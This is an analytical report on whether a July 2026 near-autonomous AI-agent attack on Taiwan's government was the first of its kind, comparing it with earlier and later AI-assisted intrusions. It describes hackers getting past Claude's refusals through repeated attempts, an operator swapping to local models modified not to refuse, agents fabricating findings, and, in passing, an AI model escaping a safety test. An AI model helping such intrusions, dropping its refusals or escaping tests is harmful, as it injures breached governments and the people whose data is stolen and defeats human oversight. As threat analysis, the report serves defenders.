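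The two operations had a similar design. The 2025 campaign also used a coordinating program to divide the attack into small tasks for sub-agents, which kept written notes so that work could resume days later. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

The main difference is that people had to approve certain steps. They decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen logins on other systems, and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator then took two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the attack.

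Dream describes no such approvals in Taiwan, but they would have been easy to miss. An operator who spent ten minutes reviewing each of the 12 attack waves would have worked for only two hours over four days. If that happened, the Taiwan attack was about as autonomous as the 2025 campaign, which came ten months earlier.

Claude also made things up, reporting logins that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic writes that the attackers had to check every result carefully, and calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The Taiwan tool had separate agents recheck findings, which is the best technical reason to think it was more autonomous than Claude was in that attack.

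Outside experts questioned how autonomous the 2025 campaign was. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, who called it "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions. She found the 90% figure hard to accept because Claude's errors needed manual correction. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many parts of the story were plausible but probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but was alarmed that AI had largely coordinated them.

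MODA, Taiwan's digital ministry, called the July attack a "hybrid approach", nearly the same words Mitrokotsa used. If human involvement means the 2025 campaign wasn't the first of its kind, it may also rule out the Taiwan attack.

Other critics objected to how little Anthropic had published. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant complaining that the company "didn't give defenders a single IOC", meaning a technical trace to search for. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck made the same complaint about Dream nine months later. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator that he was being manipulated by people who wanted "regulatory capture", or rules that favour established companies. His argument concerns Anthropic's motives, not whether its account was accurate.

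Anthropic had one advantage over Dream in judging what the human operators did. Because it runs Claude on its own servers, their instructions passed through its systems as they worked, so it did not have to rely on files the attackers left behind. But it could not see what the operators did without Claude.

### Mexico from December 2025

Hackers who used AI against the Mexican government stole far more than the Taiwan intruders did. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives figures from the company Gambit Security, which counted nine federal and state agencies attacked between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle registrations. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the 195 million presumably includes duplicates, companies or people who have died.

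Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* counts six government bodies, but only for the nine days from 27 December to 4 January. The two companies are probably describing the same hackers, because Trend Micro matched its findings to earlier published reports on one group.

The AI had a smaller role than in the Taiwan attack. It searched internal networks, wrote small programs and copied databases, but the hackers watched what it did and interrupted when they wanted it to change direction. Trend Micro concludes that they used it mainly as an assistant. The model was Claude. It often refused when the hackers told it outright that the target was a government, but they got past the refusals after repeated attempts. Gambit Security found that they also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

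Trend Micro could describe the human role in such detail because the hackers' conversations with the agent were on a server they had left exposed. The evidence that people kept intervening in that case is therefore much better than the evidence that nobody intervened in the Taiwan attack.

Taiwan was not the first government to lose data to hackers using an AI agent. Gambit Security published its first account of the Mexican case on 24 February, more than four months before the Taiwan attack began. The Mexican case doesn't rule out the narrower claim about autonomy.

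Trend Micro also saw attacks fail in some networks, where the agent could not move further because the victim had set up its systems well. This suggests that weaknesses in Taiwan's systems contributed a lot to the July result, however good the tool was.

### Cases close to July 2026

The hacker Unit 42 exposed, who ran a DeepSeek model through Hermes in May 2026, used some of the same software as the Taiwan operator. OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the hacker used the AI to scan, exploit and compromise systems autonomously. Tenable, however, attributes the confirmed damage to the hacker's manual work.

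Tenable's account is more convincing because it separates the two kinds of work, while the OECD text is a short AI-generated summary. Tenable also lists no government among the victims. The case shows that someone had tried a similar method before July, but it is a weak candidate for the first attack of its kind.

In July, investigators also found a Hermes agent inside Thailand's finance ministry. This case would challenge the Taiwan attack's status as the first of its kind only if the agent had got in before 1 July and had operated largely without human involvement, and the discovery date does not establish either.

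Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on activity between December 2025 and August 2026, describes another attack that could have been the first of its kind. A Russian-speaking group, whose methods match those of Russian state espionage, used Claude in a break-in at a North African government's technology authority. The group took registry data on more than half a million companies and more than 300,000 national identity records, over 100 times the number of personnel records that Dream counted in Taiwan.

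Anthropic gives no date for that break-in, so it may have happened before July. The group had automated much of its work, including rebuilding its malware whenever a security product detected it. But Claude carried out parts of the intrusions under the group's direction, and people stepped in to refine the instructions. This looks closer to the 2025 campaign than to what Dream describes.

The same report describes a more autonomous attack on private companies. An affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and copied login tokens belonging to more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of the work. Taiwan's case is therefore unusual more for combining autonomy with a government target than for the autonomy itself.

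In its report, Anthropic finds that attackers of every kind, from state services to individuals, now work the way it described in 2025. People still choose the targets and review what the agents steal.

### Cases reported after August

An attack that began after July can't have been the first, but later cases help show how unusual the Taiwan tool was. In September, the security company Hunt.io reported an attack in which a single false positive led to more than 27 failed tests. If the Taiwan tool's rechecking worked as Dream describes, it was better designed than the tool Hunt.io found, and attackers didn't automatically get self-checking by using agents.

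Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published on 4 November, describes the attack closest in design to the one on Taiwan's government. One person, based in Taiwan, used 12 AI agents with partly overlapping roles to attack hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The targets included government emergency services, banks, universities and military systems. Acronis confirmed that the attacker broke into universities and providers of emergency services and stole medical and personal data. It saw no clear goal beyond compromising as many organisations as possible, presumably for money.

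The commercial models helped the operator build the system but repeatedly refused to take part in attacks. Some asked for proof that the work was legal. The operator then switched to less capable models that ran locally and had been modified not to refuse. The agents made frequent mistakes and produced more information than one person could easily handle.

The operator had also told the agents not to bother him or her, and they sometimes made poor choices as a result. For example, they passed over a Honduran military base because they decided it was outside their task. This system might have as good a claim to be the first of its kind as the one in Taiwan, if the test is how rarely the agents consulted a person. But Acronis treats that freedom as a weakness, and the case suggests that autonomy is a poor measure of skill.

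Acronis investigated the system in the weeks before its report, but the operator may have started much earlier. An attack that became public after the one on Taiwan's government could still have happened before it.

Dream's October post describes an attack on 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The intruder then concentrated on three servers in an environment affiliated with the US government. Dream found Claude Code on the attacker's systems, and an AI security tool set up to use two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi. It had no direct evidence that AI wrote the attack programs, though their style suggested it. Dream concluded that the operation did not appear fully autonomous.

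This is mildly reassuring about Dream's judgement, because a company determined to find autonomous attacks could have emphasised those tools more, especially with a US government victim.

Silent Lynx, the group with suspected links to Kazakhstan, had a larger effect on a government but apparently used AI for less of the work. Antoniuk reports that the Singaporean company CloudSEK found the group's exposed server, which held more than a dozen gigabytes of data. The hackers had access to Tajikistan's national railway network from at least mid-August to early October. They also used one railway employee's login to enter the platform that the country's ministries use to exchange official letters, and took thousands of documents connected with the defence ministry. In Taiwan, too, an ordinary employee's account gave access to systems far beyond that person's office.

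The group's Hermes agent helped with scouting, collecting data and erasing traces. The operator gave it instructions in Russian from a phone and had allowed it to run some potentially destructive commands without asking. CloudSEK's findings, as Antoniuk reports them, don't suggest that the agent planned the campaign.

After the Taiwan attack, Tenable forecast that similar tools would probably be used against targets elsewhere within three to six months. The Tajikistan case roughly fits that forecast, as Hermes was in use there by the autumn. But people were already using Hermes for attacks before July, so the forecast was fairly likely to come true.

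### Which claim survives

"World-first" is the easiest version of the claim to reject, because nobody can rule out an earlier attack that its victims never noticed or never disclosed. Attacks on companies also count against it. JADEPUFFER, the extortion campaign run by an AI agent, was public before Dream's post, and Tenable calls the attacker behind it "the first documented agentic threat actor". Tenable's claim is doubtful too, because in November 2025 Anthropic had already described agents carrying out break-ins.

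Becker's more personal claim survives, but it only tells us about his own experience.

The most informative claim the evidence supports is that this was the first publicly known near-autonomous attack on a government. This is CyberScoop's wording with Dream's more careful adjective, "near-autonomous". The Mexican hackers supervised their agent too closely for their attack to qualify. The group in Anthropic's 2025 report had people approve each major step, while Dream reports that the Taiwan tool moved between steps by itself. Cases that became public after 12 August don't affect the claim, even if some of the attacks happened earlier.

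The claim that this attack was the first of its kind depends heavily on Dream's account of the four days. If the archive turned out to show that a person had approved each wave beforehand, the 2025 campaign would have a better claim to being first. Lagonsin's "one of the first documented cases" would still be correct, so it is the safest wording for anyone who hasn't seen the archive. Chen Burshan of Skyhawk Security was similarly careful, telling SC Media that the attack "may be" the first publicly reported case.

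### How the known cases came to light

Trey Ford of Bugcrowd told SC Media that the attack on Taiwan was "not the first AI-driven government attack" but "the first one we've heard about". If Ford meant any attack in which AI did much of the work, there were earlier ones, including the 2025 campaign and the Mexican intrusions. But both were public by February 2026, so Taiwan's was not the first we had heard about. If Ford meant attacks as autonomous as the one Dream describes, the claim that there were earlier ones is a guess, because nobody has found any.

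It is a reasonable guess because of how investigators learned of the known ones:

| Case | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Claude campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's monitoring of its own model |
| Mexican government | A server the hackers left exposed |
| Unit 42's Hermes user | A badly configured agent that exposed the hacker's workspace |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | An archive that Dream found online |
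| North African authority | Anthropic's monitoring of its own model |
| Silent Lynx | A server the hackers left exposed |

In four of these six cases, outsiders found files the attackers had left unprotected. In the other two, the attackers used a commercial model whose maker was watching for misuse. An attacker who secured the server and ran an open-weight model on private machines would have avoided both kinds of discovery.

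The victim might notice the break-in but would have trouble telling that AI was behind it if the activity in the logs looked like a security scan, as Hogue-Spears said of the Taiwan case. A government could therefore have investigated an autonomous attack and recorded it as the work of human hackers.

The known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers, and perhaps individuals and small groups compared with well-run intelligence services. Nobody can work out from these cases how many attacks remain hidden, because nobody knows what proportion of operators leave files exposed. If one in ten did, the four exposed cases would imply about 40 operations in all.

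Tenable thinks the seven incidents it collected suggest Ford is right. Seven known incidents are weak evidence of an earlier attack on a government, particularly since one of them was an AI model escaping from a safety test, with no attacker involved. Most of the cases in the table came to light by accident, which is better evidence. An earlier case could also take a long time to become public. Anthropic's September report includes activity from as far back as December 2025, so an attack from the spring of 2026 might not appear until 2027.
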